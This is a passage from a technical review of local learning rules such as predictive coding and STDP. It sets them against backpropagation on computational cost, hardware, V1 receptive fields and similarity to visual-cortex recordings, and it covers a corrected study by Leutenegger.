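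This shows that predictive coding can train a small transformer, but the researchers compared it with another looped network, not with an ordinary transformer trained by backpropagation. Because the transformer settled too slowly under the nudge, they calculated the nudged state from the curvature of the energy, using 150 to 400 inner iterations per estimate.

Work on much deeper predictive coding networks has used only easy images. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, trained networks of up to 128 layers by sending the output error directly to selected hidden layers, but only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, used the same two datasets. They arranged the units in a grid with shortcuts, which kept every unit within about 18 steps of the output even though the computation was 255 steps long. This network reached 97.6% on MNIST and 88.1%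 on Fashion-MNIST.

Other local methods have trained far larger language models. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests models of 125 to 400 million parameters in which each block of layers has its own loss. The models' later blocks barely improved on the representation they received from earlier ones.

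## What do local rules cost or save in time, memory and energy?

On graphics processors, predictive coding usually takes more computation and time than backpropagation. With ten inference steps, it needs about seven times as many operations per weight update, and on ImageNet it took 7 to 12 times as long to train the same network. Researchers have measured savings in narrower settings: a faster way to simulate predictive coding, half as many weights for compressing images, and shorter training times in one fine-tuning study, though its software may explain the difference. The main practical argument for local rules is that they could use little energy when learning on neuromorphic chips, but for the image classifiers described so far, this benefit is still largely expected rather than measured.

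### Counting operations

Most of the computation in training is multiplication by weight matrices. If one multiplication in every layer counts as a pass, backpropagation needs three passes per update: one to compute the output, one to send the errors back and one to compute the weight changes. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (Zahid, Guo and Fountas, 2023) uses the same factor of three, which is the usual estimate for modern networks.

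Predictive coding starts with the same forward pass as backpropagation. Each inference step then sends the errors back through the weights and recomputes the predictions from the new activities.

| Operation | Passes in backpropagation | Passes in predictive coding with T inference steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1 | 1 |
| Sending errors back | 1 | T |
| Recomputing predictions | 0 | T |
| Computing weight changes | 1 | 1 |
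| Total | 3 | 2T + 2 |

A network of L layers therefore needs about 3L multiplications with backpropagation and (2T + 2)L with predictive coding. With T = 10, predictive coding needs about 7.3 times as many multiplications. The ratio rises with depth because the error moves back only one layer per step, so deeper networks need a larger T. In the 20-layer network where the error took nearly 100 steps to reach the first layer, the ratio would be about 67.

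Incremental predictive coding also computes weight changes at every step, so each step takes three passes. Each weight update takes as little computation as in backpropagation, but the network makes T updates on each batch.

With ten inference steps, standard predictive coding would have to learn from about a seventh as many updates as backpropagation to make up for its extra computation. It made faster progress per update in some of the experiments on interference, but that alone does not show that it saves computation.

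### Work and time on parallel hardware

Energy use depends largely on the total work, but training time also depends on how much of that work the hardware can do at once. Backpropagation has to go through the layers in order, but Cardoni and Leroux point out that predictive coding can update all its layers in parallel. The survey *Predictive Coding* (2022) presents local computation as a possible way around backpropagation's limitations.

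Suppose a machine has separate hardware for each layer, and one multiplication takes one unit of time in any layer. Backpropagation then takes about 2L units, since it can compute a layer's weight changes while the error moves on. Predictive coding takes L units for the forward pass, two for each inference step and one for the weight changes. In a ten-layer network, the error needs at least nine steps to reach the first hidden layer:

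| Method | Total multiplications | Time units |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 30 | 20 |
| Predictive coding, T = 9 | 200 | 29 |

Parallel hardware removes most of predictive coding's speed disadvantage, but predictive coding is still slower than backpropagation. The total amount of computation does not change.

Zahid and colleagues prove that if a network starts from a forward pass, a layer's error must stay at zero until the number of steps equals the layer's distance from the output. This holds for standard predictive coding and for the version with fixed predictions. They conclude that the variants they examined are "provably guaranteed to be slower" than backpropagation under identical conditions. Updating even and odd layers alternately, as in the ImageNet experiment, moves the error two layers per iteration, but each iteration then requires two successive updates.

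The proof limits the number of steps but not the duration of each step. An analog circuit that settled through its own physics might make each step so short that the number of steps would hardly matter. However, Goemaere and colleagues state that no such hardware for predictive coding exists yet.

Zahid and colleagues also question how much locality predictive coding gains. They think its requirement that forward and feedback weights match is easier to meet than backpropagation's requirement for weight transport. But they find it unclear whether predictive coding is more local than the best proposed versions of backpropagation that learn feedback weights separately.

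### Measured training times

Casnici and colleagues compared the two methods on an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics processor in August 2025. The networks in each pair had the same architecture and reached similar accuracy, and predictive coding used ten inference steps. The table gives the time for one pass through the training data and the number of arithmetic operations per weight update.

| Dataset | Time, backpropagation | Time, predictive coding | Operations, backpropagation | Operations, predictive coding |
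|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6 s | 17.4 s | 0.74 million | 5.2 million |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.9 s | 16.6 s | 0.74 million | 5.2 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.0 s | 28.6 s | 48.7 million | 313 million |

Predictive coding needed 6.4 to 7.0 times as many operations, close to the 7.3 from the simple count. Training took only 1.5 to 2.4 times as long, probably because such small networks leave much of the processor idle and fixed overheads take up part of the time.

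The larger network that Kerjan and colleagues trained on ImageNet came closer to the expected slowdown. Training took 6.7 times as long as backpropagation with random-sign nudging and 12 times as long with centred nudging. The operation count for ten iterations predicts about 7 times as long for random-sign nudging and 14 times for centred nudging, which has to settle twice. The team expect that compiling their code would speed it up.

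The largest reported speed-up is over standard predictive coding. Goemaere and colleagues report that their method, which adjusts errors instead of activities, settles up to a thousand times faster in deep networks. Kerjan and colleagues describe the gain as more than a hundredfold. The method is faster because it needs far fewer steps. *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) describes each step as a forward pass and a backpropagation of the output error, which together take about as much work as a standard inference step.

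Even with a single inference step, this method needs four passes, one more than ordinary backpropagation. Each step also has to go through the layers in order. In a 20-layer network on fully parallel hardware, a step would therefore take about 20 times as long as a standard one, so a hundredfold reduction in steps would make settling only about five times faster.

### Memory

Backpropagation has to keep every layer's activities until the backward pass. Predictive coding also has to keep its activities, along with the errors, throughout the inference phase. In the CIFAR-10 classifier of Casnici and colleagues, the adjustable activities add 43,000 values to about 4.8 million weights. The network needs a separate set of activities for each image, so a batch of 100 images would need about 4.3 million values.

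Predictive coding saved memory when compressing and reconstructing images. Backpropagation normally uses one network to compress the image and another to reconstruct it. A generative predictive coding network can do both with the same weights, by inferring a compressed code from the image and then predicting the image from that code. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the number of weights from 2.17 million to 1.09 million. The average reconstruction error was somewhat higher, though the difference was within the variation between runs. With 35 inference steps, each update took about 20 times as many operations, and training took almost five times as long.

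This saving does not apply to the classifiers, which had the same number of weights with either method. A generative network could in principle both reconstruct and classify images, but Zahid and colleagues report that such networks consistently failed to exceed 80% accuracy on MNIST.

### Chips for predictive coding

*Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) proposes a digital chip with a separate core for each neuron. Each core stores its neuron's activity and incoming weights. It multiplies the neuron's error by those weights and sends the results back to the neurons that made the prediction, so the chip needs only one copy of each weight. The chip uses incremental predictive coding, so it needs no separate learning phase.

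In a layer of n neurons fully connected to its neighbours, each core handles its n inputs and n feedback signals one after another, while all the cores work at once. The number of clock cycles per update is therefore proportional to n, whereas a processor that handles one connection at a time needs n² operations. For n = 1,000, this is roughly 2,000 cycles compared with a million operations.

This comparison does not support the claim in the paper's title, because graphics processors already handle many connections at once and backpropagation would also run faster with one core per neuron. Oh tested learning on five simple functions in a Python simulation, using the same points for training and evaluation. The chip layout for a small network passed its design checks, but Oh reports no measurements from a working chip.

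In a 2024 survey, N'dri and colleagues found few implementations of predictive coding on neuromorphic platforms. One implementation reproduced eye-blink conditioning, in which an animal learns to blink at a signal, with far fewer neurons than other methods. They infer lower power consumption from the smaller number of neurons. Equilibrium propagation has more physical demonstrations. Kerjan and colleagues list several, all of them very small networks, built from resistors, memristors and elastic parts.

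### Why event-driven chips suit STDP

Training a spiking network with backpropagation takes extra memory because each neuron's state changes over time. The standard approach treats every time step as another layer and stores the states for the backward pass. A network of 10,000 neurons simulated for 100 steps would need to store a million membrane potentials per image.

With STDP, each neuron needs one or two decaying traces of its recent spikes, so the same network would store at most 20,000 traces, however long the simulation runs. When a neuron at either end of a connection spikes, the chip uses the other neuron's trace to update the connection and can then discard the spike. STDP needs no backward pass because it does not use an error from later layers.

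Caviglia and colleagues note that these operations suit neuromorphic chips, which have limited support for synchronised communication across the chip. A silent neuron triggers almost no work. Reward-modulated STDP loses some of the memory advantage when the reward arrives late, because each connection then needs its own eligibility trace. Storing these traces could take as much memory as storing the weights.

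Training a deep STDP network can also require storing activity. Attar and colleagues trained one layer at a time and saved each finished layer's output to train the next. A chip could avoid this storage by presenting every image again for each new layer, but it would have to repeat the earlier layers' computation.

NeuroTrain, a benchmark by Caviglia and colleagues, could help quantify time and memory use because it records each experiment's training time and each network's memory footprint and sparsity. However, the published snapshot compares only accuracy. The accompanying figure for computing time, about 850 GPU hours, covers all the experiments together, so it doesn't separate local rules from backpropagation. GPU times would also be a poor guide to resource use on event-driven chips.

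### Spike counts and energy

Researchers can estimate a spiking network's energy use by counting the operations its spikes trigger and assuming an energy cost for each. In the network of Attar and colleagues, an average of 995 of the readout's 17,408 inputs are active for an MNIST image, and 3,101 of 24,704 for a CIFAR-10 image. The CIFAR-10 readout has 40 neurons, so processing only the active inputs takes about 124,000 additions, compared with 988,000 multiply-add operations for all inputs. This is an eightfold reduction in operations, but energy use may not fall by the same factor.

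The network also kept most of its accuracy when the team removed late spikes. They estimated the share of spikes needed to keep 95% of the full accuracy and used it as a proxy for the number of operations. But they removed the spikes after the earlier layers had produced them, so the test shows a possible saving only in the readout.

The spike count also leaves out the front end, which processes every pixel before there are any spikes. Accuracy fell to chance without the front end, so a fair energy estimate would have to include it. Attar and colleagues left direct energy measurements and tests on neuromorphic hardware to future work.

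### Fine-tuning on a device

A device may need to adapt when its sensor drifts or the lighting changes. In September 2025, Cardoni and Leroux proposed training a network with backpropagation in a data centre and then adapting it on the device with predictive coding.

They simulated the changes by turning images upside down, rotating them by 20 degrees or adding noise. The table gives the average time for one pass through the training data on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor.

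| Dataset | Network | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Three fully connected layers | 1.88 s | 2.93 s |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG5 | 9.48 s | 4.34 s |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG7 | 10.48 s | 5.16 s |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG9 | 8.48 s | 5.43 s |

Predictive coding took about half as long as backpropagation in the convolutional networks, although it needs more operations even with one inference step. The software is a likely reason, because the researchers used a different library for each method. Casnici and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, which also suggests that the speed-up does not come from the algorithm itself.

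The time difference also affects the accuracy comparison. Predictive coding's slight lead in VGG5 on upside-down images comes from comparing each method's best accuracy within 350 seconds of training. In that time, predictive coding made about 80 passes through the data, while backpropagation made only 37. On rotated and noisy images, predictive coding matched or exceeded backpropagation in VGG5 but was slightly less accurate in VGG7. Its accuracy fell further in VGG9.

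These experiments show that predictive coding can adapt a network trained with backpropagation. Cardoni and Leroux ran them in the cloud and did not measure energy, so the results don't show whether predictive coding can do this efficiently on a small device. They also retrained the networks on the entire altered training set with correct labels, and a sensor in the field would rarely have the full set or the labels. They plan to measure training times on embedded and neuromorphic hardware, and suggest learning without labels as a further step.

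## Do local rules learn the receptive fields found in early visual cortex?

Predictive coding and STDP can both learn receptive fields like those of V1 cells when they train on natural images. Units in some of these networks also respond less when a stimulus extends beyond their receptive fields, as many V1 cells do. In one comparison with macaque recordings, STDP matched the shapes of V1 receptive fields better than two standard methods did. These results are weak evidence that the brain uses either rule, because many other learning methods, including backpropagation, also produce oriented receptive fields.

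### What V1 cells respond to

A V1 cell responds to a small part of the visual field, usually most strongly to an edge or bar at one orientation. Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* describes the receptive fields of simple cells, one type of V1 cell, as localised, oriented and bandpass. A bandpass cell responds most strongly to stripes of a certain width and less to finer or coarser ones. In another paper, Olshausen and Field (1996) give the usual bandwidth as 1 to 2 octaves, where an octave is a doubling of the number of stripes per degree of visual angle.

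Simple cells have separate regions that prefer light and dark, so an edge has to fall in the right place for them to respond. Complex cells also prefer one orientation, but they respond to an edge over a range of positions, whichever side is brighter.

Stimuli outside a cell's receptive field also affect its response. In surround suppression, the cell responds less when a pattern in its receptive field continues into the surrounding area. In end-stopping, a related effect, the response to a short bar falls as the bar gets longer.

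Researchers often describe a simple cell's field with a Gabor function, a striped pattern that fades out from its centre:

G(x, y) = exp(−x²/2σ_x² − y²/2σ_y²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

Here x runs across the stripes and y along them, f is the number of stripe cycles per degree, σ_x and σ_y set the width and length of the field, and φ sets where the light and dark stripes fall. Two numbers summarise the shape:

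n_x = f · σ_x and n_y = f · σ_y

A larger n_x means more stripes, and a larger n_y means longer stripes. Moving, rotating or enlarging the whole field changes neither number. With f = 2 cycles per degree and σ_x = 0.2 degrees, n_x is 0.4 and the bandwidth at half the peak response is about 1.5 octaves, which is typical of V1. Doubling σ_x adds stripes and narrows the bandwidth to about 0.7 octaves.

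### Sparse coding and independent component analysis

Sparse coding and independent component analysis (ICA), two of the label-free methods that Illing and colleagues tested, are also the usual comparison methods for V1 fields. Sparse coding reconstructs an image patch I from features φᵢ with activities aᵢ, and minimises

‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ · Σᵢ log(1 + aᵢ²)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, with weight λ. The penalty favours a few strong activities over many moderate ones. For example, activities of 2 and 0 have a penalty of 1.61, while two activities of 1.41, which have the same sum of squares, have a penalty of 2.20.

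According to *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels* (Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer, 2005), a model of natural images develops receptive fields like those of simple and complex cells when it maximizes the sparseness of its responses, as in sparse coding, or their independence, as in ICA.

Olshausen and Field showed that linear Hebbian rules that find principal components do not learn a full set of simple-cell fields. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) explain that principal component analysis removes only correlations between pairs of pixels, whereas ICA also uses relationships among larger groups of pixels. Oriented fields therefore show that a rule has learned more than pairwise correlations, but they do not show which rule produced them.

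### End-stopping as a prediction error

Rao and Ballard trained their 1999 predictive coding network on patches from five natural images, which they first passed through a contrast filter like the retina's. The first level had three modules side by side, each with 32 units that represented a patch of 16 × 16 pixels. The second level's 128 units drew on all three modules and covered 16 × 26 pixels. After several thousand patches, the first level's weights resembled oriented edges and bars, and the second level's resembled combinations of them.

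The first version of the network had a built-in window that gave less weight to pixels near the edge of each patch. In another version, Rao and Ballard removed the window and added the logarithmic penalty that sparse coding uses. The units then developed localised, Gabor-like fields, so prediction was not the only source of the V1-like structure.

End-stopping appeared in the first level's error neurons. In natural images, an edge in one small region usually continues into the next, so the second level learned to predict long bars well and isolated short bars badly. Suppose a first-level unit has an activity of 1 for both a short bar and a long bar, and the second level predicts 0.2 for the short bar and 0.9 for the long one. The error neuron's response falls from 0.8 for the short bar to 0.1 for the long one.

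Rao and Ballard counted a neuron as end-stopped if its response to long bars was less than half its peak response. By this measure, 28 of the 32 error neurons in the central module were end-stopped. When they disabled feedback from the second level, only five were.

The version with the sparsity penalty also showed surround suppression. Adding a surrounding grating at the same orientation as the central one reduced one error neuron's response by 85% compared with the central grating alone, while adding one at a different orientation raised it by 19%.

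Rao and Ballard noted that, besides feedback, inhibition between neurons in the same area could also contribute to these effects, and that they could rewrite their equations so that this inhibition replaced some of the feedback. Spratling (2012), in *Unsupervised learning of generative and discriminative weights encoding elementary image components*, points out that the results came from different versions of the model, with a linear version producing the end-stopping and a non-linear version producing the Gabor-like fields.

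### A closer comparison with V1 and V2

Spratling wanted a single predictive coding model to explain both how V1 receptive fields form and how the cells then respond. The model calculates each error by dividing the input by its prediction, so an error of 1 means the prediction is correct. It learns its feedforward and feedback weights separately, which avoids weight transport, and it allows only positive activities and weights.

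Spratling trained 180 units on 11 × 11 pixel patches from ten natural images. A contrast filter first split each image into ON and OFF signals. Gabor functions fitted the learned fields well, with a median error of 13% of the field's total squared strength. Each unit's ON and OFF inputs came from separate regions, as they do in simple cells, although the learning rule treated both kinds of input the same way.

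The shapes of the fields covered the range Dario Ringach had measured in macaque V1. Some fields were also wider than they were long, a shape missing from the macaque sample. Spratling excluded the 24 units with the worst Gabor fits from this comparison.

The trained units reproduced several other properties of V1 cells. For example, raising the contrast of a grating increased a unit's response without changing its preferred orientation, and adding a second grating at another orientation reduced the response. Surround suppression was missing because every unit received input from the same small patch, so no unit represented the surrounding area. The effect appeared when Spratling built a larger network with nine overlapping patches and a second stage.

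The units were more selective than real cells. On a scale where 0 means a cell responds equally to all images and 1 means it responds to only one, the units averaged 0.95. One study of V1 measured 0.78, and another measured 0.41 to 0.62. Spratling expected some difference because the model's units have no spontaneous activity.

Spratling compared the model's second stage with V2, the next visual area, using a published set of 66 angles made from two short bars, plus 12 single bars. The median second-stage unit gave at least half its peak response to a continuous group of 7 stimuli, compared with 8 for V2 cells and 10 for first-stage units.

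The preference for angles over single bars matched less well. If R_angle and R_bar are a cell's strongest responses to each kind of stimulus, the index

(R_angle − R_bar) / (R_angle + R_bar)

is 0 when they are equal and 0.33 when the response to an angle is twice as strong. Most V2 cells fall between −0.33 and 0.33, but many of the model's units had much higher values.

### Selectivity in deeper networks

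In *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response*, Dora, Bohte and Pennartz (2021) extended predictive coding to four areas and trained the network without labels on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. The first area's weights became oriented even though the network received ordinary colour images with no contrast filter. The evidence is pictures of the weights, and the team did not fit Gabor functions or compare the fields with recorded cells.

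They mainly measured how responses change from one area to the next. They used the kurtosis of a neuron's responses as a measure of its selectivity. Kurtosis is high when a few images produce much stronger responses than the rest. For example, a neuron that responds with equal strength to 1% of images and not at all to the others has a kurtosis of about 95, but if it responds to half the images, its kurtosis is −2.

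Average selectivity rose from each area to the next, as experiments have found along the visual pathway. It also rose in linear networks without penalties on activity or weights, so the penalties did not cause the increase. The team excluded the many neurons that never responded to any image. In the third area, only 694 of 6,272 neurons were active, so the result describes a small part of that area.

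Sparseness, the kurtosis across all neurons for one image, depended much more on the settings. It rose through all four areas with the penalties, but rose and then fell without them. Experiments disagree about how sparseness changes along the visual pathway, and Dora and colleagues suggest that similar differences between brain areas might explain why. Because the model can fit more than one experimental result, a match on sparseness is less informative.

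### STDP compared with macaque recordings

In 2021, Tushar Chauhan, Timothée Masquelier and Benoit Cottereau made the most detailed comparison between STDP and V1 cells. In *Sub-Optimality of the Early Visual System Explained Through Biologically Plausible Plasticity*, they trained an STDP network, a sparse coding model and an ICA model on the same 100,000 patches of natural scenes, in the same order. Each patch covered 3 × 3 degrees in 15 × 15 pixels. The STDP network had 225 neurons, winner-take-all competition and a retina-like filter whose responses set the spike times. Only the earliest 10% of spikes reached the neurons.

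The team compared the shapes of the learned fields with those of 93 macaque cells, and their orientation tuning with that of 308 cells. They measured tuning width as the rotation from the preferred orientation that halves the response.

They also calculated how far each model's distribution was from the macaque distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p · log₂(p/q)

where p is the macaque probability of a value and q is the model's. It gives the average number of extra bits needed to encode the macaque data with a code designed for the model, so lower is better.

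| Measure | Macaque V1 | STDP | Sparse coding | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with n_x and n_y both below 0.5 | 59.1% | 82.2% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Divergence in shape, n_x and n_y together | – | 3.0 bits | 8.4 bits | 14.6 bits |
| Divergence in n_x alone | – | 1.3 bits | 1.4 bits | 7.6 bits |
| Divergence in n_y alone | – | 0.4 bits | 3.8 bits | 14.0 bits |
| Most common tuning width | 19.1° | 15.1° | 8.5° | 9.1° |
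| Divergence in tuning width | – | 0.29 bits | 3.5 bits | 2.4 bits |

STDP was closest to the macaque data on every measure. Many macaque fields are compact, with few stripes and little elongation, which makes them less sharply tuned edge detectors. Sparse coding and ICA mostly learned longer fields with narrower tuning. STDP's advantage over sparse coding came almost entirely from the length of the stripes, since the two were nearly equal on n_x. But STDP produced more compact fields than the macaque sample contains.

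The divergence depends partly on how finely the data are divided. If fields are split into only two groups, those inside and those outside the square where n_x and n_y are below 0.5, the divergence is 0.2 bits for STDP, 1.0 for ICA and 1.8 for sparse coding. STDP still has the lowest value, but ICA and sparse coding swap ranks. The full calculation heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to shapes found in macaques, even uncommon ones.

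The comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rule, because each model prepared its input differently and the ICA model had only 150 units. The STDP network's receptive fields are weighted sums of small round filters, which may favour compact shapes. The team also chose its settings from a range they considered realistic for V1, which may have improved the match.

Other versions of the comparison methods might have done better. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that models minimising reconstruction error can also learn compact fields if they include a threshold or similar non-linear step. Spratling lists several sparse models that learn them.

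STDP can also learn filters like those of ICA. In *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons*, Savin, Joshi and Triesch (2010) combined STDP with other forms of plasticity in a single model neuron, and the neuron learned an oriented filter from natural scenes. The shape of a receptive field therefore depends on the rest of the model as well as on STDP.

### Learning to suppress predictable spikes

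Predictive Coding Light is a spiking network that learns by STDP to suppress predictable activity. It has no error neurons and does not minimise the energy function used in standard predictive coding. N'dri, Barbier and colleagues described it in *Predictive Coding Light* at a computer vision workshop in 2023. A paper on the network appeared in *Nature Communications* in October 2025 (Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies, FIAS, 2025).

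The workshop version receives input from an event camera, which sends a signal whenever a pixel becomes brighter or darker. A layer of simple cells responds to these signals and excites a layer of complex cells. STDP trains the excitatory connections and two sets of inhibitory ones, one between neighbouring simple cells and the other from complex cells back to simple cells.

Suppose simple cell A usually fires just before its neighbour B. STDP strengthens the inhibitory connection from A to B, so A's spikes increasingly prevent B from firing. This loses little information, because B was already likely to fire after A. Normalisation limits the total inhibition each cell receives.

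When the team trained the network on moving bars, its simple cells learned oriented, Gabor-like receptive fields. Complex cells often received their strongest input from simple cells with similar orientations but different arrangements of light and dark, which made the complex cells less sensitive to whether a bar was light or dark.

The simple cells also showed surround suppression. Their response to the longest simulated bars was about 50% below its peak with both kinds of learned inhibition. The drop was 40% with only the inhibition between simple cells and 17% with only the inhibition from complex cells. The effect disappeared without either kind. The drop was 57% for real bars filmed with an event camera.

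To test whether the suppressed spikes were redundant, the team trained a separate classifier to read each bar's position, size, orientation and direction from the simple cells' spikes. Learned inhibition removed more than half the spikes and reduced accuracy by about 5% on average. Deleting a similar number of spikes at random reduced accuracy 2.5 times as much.

These results show that local rules can learn surround suppression without dedicated error neurons, but the team tested suppression in a network trained only on simulated bars. They did not compare the receptive fields or the amount of suppression with measurements from individual V1 cells.

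A newer version adds excitatory connections with delays of 100 to 500 milliseconds, so that past activity can influence later responses. N'dri, Barbier and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictive Coding Light+* that this version reproduces an experiment on sequence learning in mouse V1. It can also fill in the activity expected from a hand gesture when the later part of the input is missing.

### What the fields reveal about the learning rule

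Oriented fields are weak evidence for one learning rule over another, because many different rules produce them. Spratling lists more than a dozen other algorithms that learn Gabor-like fields from natural images, including sparse coding, ICA and several kinds of competitive network. All of them represent each image with few active units, either because of an explicit penalty or because the units compete.

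Backpropagation can also produce oriented receptive fields. AlexNet was trained by backpropagation to label photographs, and its first layer contains many striped filters at different orientations. The error signal came from class labels, so the filters did not require a local rule or training to reconstruct the image.

Some V1-like properties come from the input filter. Spratling and Chauhan's team both reconstructed each field as a weighted sum of copies of a contrast filter. Such a sum cannot contain stripe widths that the filter removes, so even random weights would give a bandpass field. The filter is round, so it favours no orientation, but a random field can still have a weak orientation preference if an ON input lies beside an OFF input by chance. Only a comparison with an untrained network can show how much of the measured tuning comes from learning.

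The learned fields also depend on the training images and the number of simple cells. When N'dri and colleagues replaced the moving bars with moving photographs, the same STDP rule produced mostly vertical and horizontal fields, many with a single light or dark stripe. Increasing the number of simple cells, again without changing the rule, gave a wider range of orientations.

Suppression of predictable input is more specific than orientation tuning, but it also has several possible causes. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* describes networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to keep their activity low. These networks developed parts of predictive coding even though their training goal did not include prediction errors.

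None of the receptive-field studies by Rao and Ballard, Spratling, Dora's team, Chauhan's team or N'dri's team trained the same network with backpropagation or tested a fully untrained version. Their comparisons addressed other questions, such as whether feedback causes end-stopping or whether STDP fits macaque data better than ICA.

N'dri and colleagues came closest to an untrained control in their work on Predictive Coding Light+, where they compared learned delayed connections with random and shuffled ones. Only the learned connections filled in the missing part of the gesture, so learning was necessary for that effect, but the test did not cover the receptive fields. Researchers would need to train one network with several rules, and compare each result with the same network before training, to separate the effect of a learning rule from those of the filter, the images and the architecture.

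## Do locally trained networks match V1 recordings better than backpropagation-trained ones?

The evidence so far does not show that locally trained networks match V1 recordings better than backpropagation-trained ones. In 2026, Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, trained the same network with several learning rules and compared each version, along with an untrained control, with recordings from visual cortex. The receptive-field studies did not include this kind of experiment.

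In the project's corrected results, the untrained network matches V1 recordings best, followed by STDP, backpropagation and predictive coding, with STDP only slightly ahead of backpropagation. An early report from the project claimed that both STDP and predictive coding keep a network closer to V1 than backpropagation does, but a software error had distorted the results for those two rules only. The ranking also depends on the method of comparison. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, found in November that backpropagation did best when a regression model predicted V1 responses from each network's features.

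### Comparing a network with a brain

A network layer might have 32 units, while a scan of V1 measures activity in hundreds of small blocks of tissue called voxels. No unit corresponds to any particular voxel. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the need to match them by comparing which images produce similar activity patterns in the network and in V1.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how to compare two systems' responses to images. The researcher records the pattern of activity that each image produces in each system, then calculates how much the patterns differ for every pair of images, often as 1 minus their correlation. This gives a dissimilarity matrix for each system, and the researcher then correlates the two matrices.

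Suppose three voxels respond to a picture of a zebra with strengths 1, 2 and 3, to a striped fence with 1, 3 and 2, and to a cloud with 3, 2 and 1. The zebra and fence patterns have a correlation of 0.5, so the distance between them is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The table gives the distances for all three pairs, and invented distances for two networks.

| Pair of images | V1 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
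| Zebra and fence | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fence and cloud | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Zebra and cloud | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Nili and colleagues recommend correlating the ranks of the distances, because a network's distances may not increase linearly with the brain's. Network A puts the three pairs in the same order as V1, so it scores 1. Network B swaps the last two pairs, so it scores 0.5. A network whose distances were unrelated to V1's would score about 0 on average.

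### One network, four rules and an untrained control

The human recordings come from *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023). Three people viewed 8,740 photographs of objects while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, used 720 of these photographs, one for each kind of object, which form 258,840 pairs. Two of the three people saw the images in the same order, so responses from the same scanning run could look alike for reasons unrelated to the images. The main analysis therefore keeps only the 210,205 pairs whose images were shown in different runs.

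The network has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 maps, followed by two fully connected layers. Leutenegger trained it on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images for 40 passes, with five random seeds for each of four learning rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and STDP. The control is the same network with its initial random weights.

In the predictive coding and STDP versions, the local rule trains only the convolutional layers. The predictive coding version resembles the generative form because each layer predicts the one below. It runs ten inference steps. The STDP version uses the pair rule but converts each activity into a random spike train of ten time steps. Unlike latency coding, this discards much of the precise timing that STDP can use.

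To compare the networks with the brain, Leutenegger enlarged the input from the 32 × 32 pixels used in training to 224 × 224 and averaged each map over all positions, so the first layer represents each photograph by 32 numbers. A network's V1 similarity is the rank correlation between this layer's matrix and each person's V1 matrix, averaged over the three people.

### The May claim and the August correction

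Leutenegger's *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (May 2026) reported that V1 similarity, measured at eight points during training, fell under every learning rule, but that predictive coding and STDP preserved far more of it than backpropagation did. Leutenegger suggested that backpropagation's error signal reshapes the early layers for the task, while local rules leave most of those layers' V1-like structure intact.

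A correction in August withdrew this claim. The error was in batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each unit's responses and divides the result by a standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the current batch during training and from stored averages during testing, but the command to switch had no effect in the code for predictive coding and STDP.

For example, a unit might have a stored mean of 3 and a stored standard deviation of 1, but respond to the test photographs with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Normalising with the stored values gives responses with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, whereas normalising with the batch's own values always gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, however far the unit has drifted. The error therefore hid a drift that can lower V1 similarity, and it affected only the two local rules.

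After repairing the code, Leutenegger measured these average changes over the whole of training:

| Rule | Change in V1 similarity |
|---|---|
| Predictive coding | −0.040 |
| Backpropagation | −0.031 |
| STDP | −0.018 |

Before the error was corrected, the same analysis had shown almost no change in V1 similarity for predictive coding or STDP. After the correction, similarity fell in all five runs of each method. It fell more for predictive coding than for backpropagation, which is the opposite of the May claim.

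The August correction still stated that training lowers similarity to V1 under every learning rule. In November, Leutenegger qualified this claim too, because the network trained with backpropagation ends up more similar to V1 than the untrained network when the analysis standardises each unit's responses.

### Scores at the end of training

The table gives the repaired scores of the trained networks and the control at 224 pixels, averaged over five seeds. It covers V1, V2 and two higher areas: the lateral occipital complex (LOC), which responds strongly to objects, and inferior temporal cortex (IT). Leutenegger compared the first layer with V1 and V2, the third with LOC, and the first fully connected layer with IT.

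| Network | V1 | V2 | LOC | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.053 | 0.029 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| STDP | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backpropagation | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

All these scores are low, partly because the recordings are noisy. Each person saw each photograph only once, and different people's V1 matrices barely agree. Leutenegger compared each person's matrix with the average of the other two and found a mean correlation of 0.051. Only the untrained network reaches this level.

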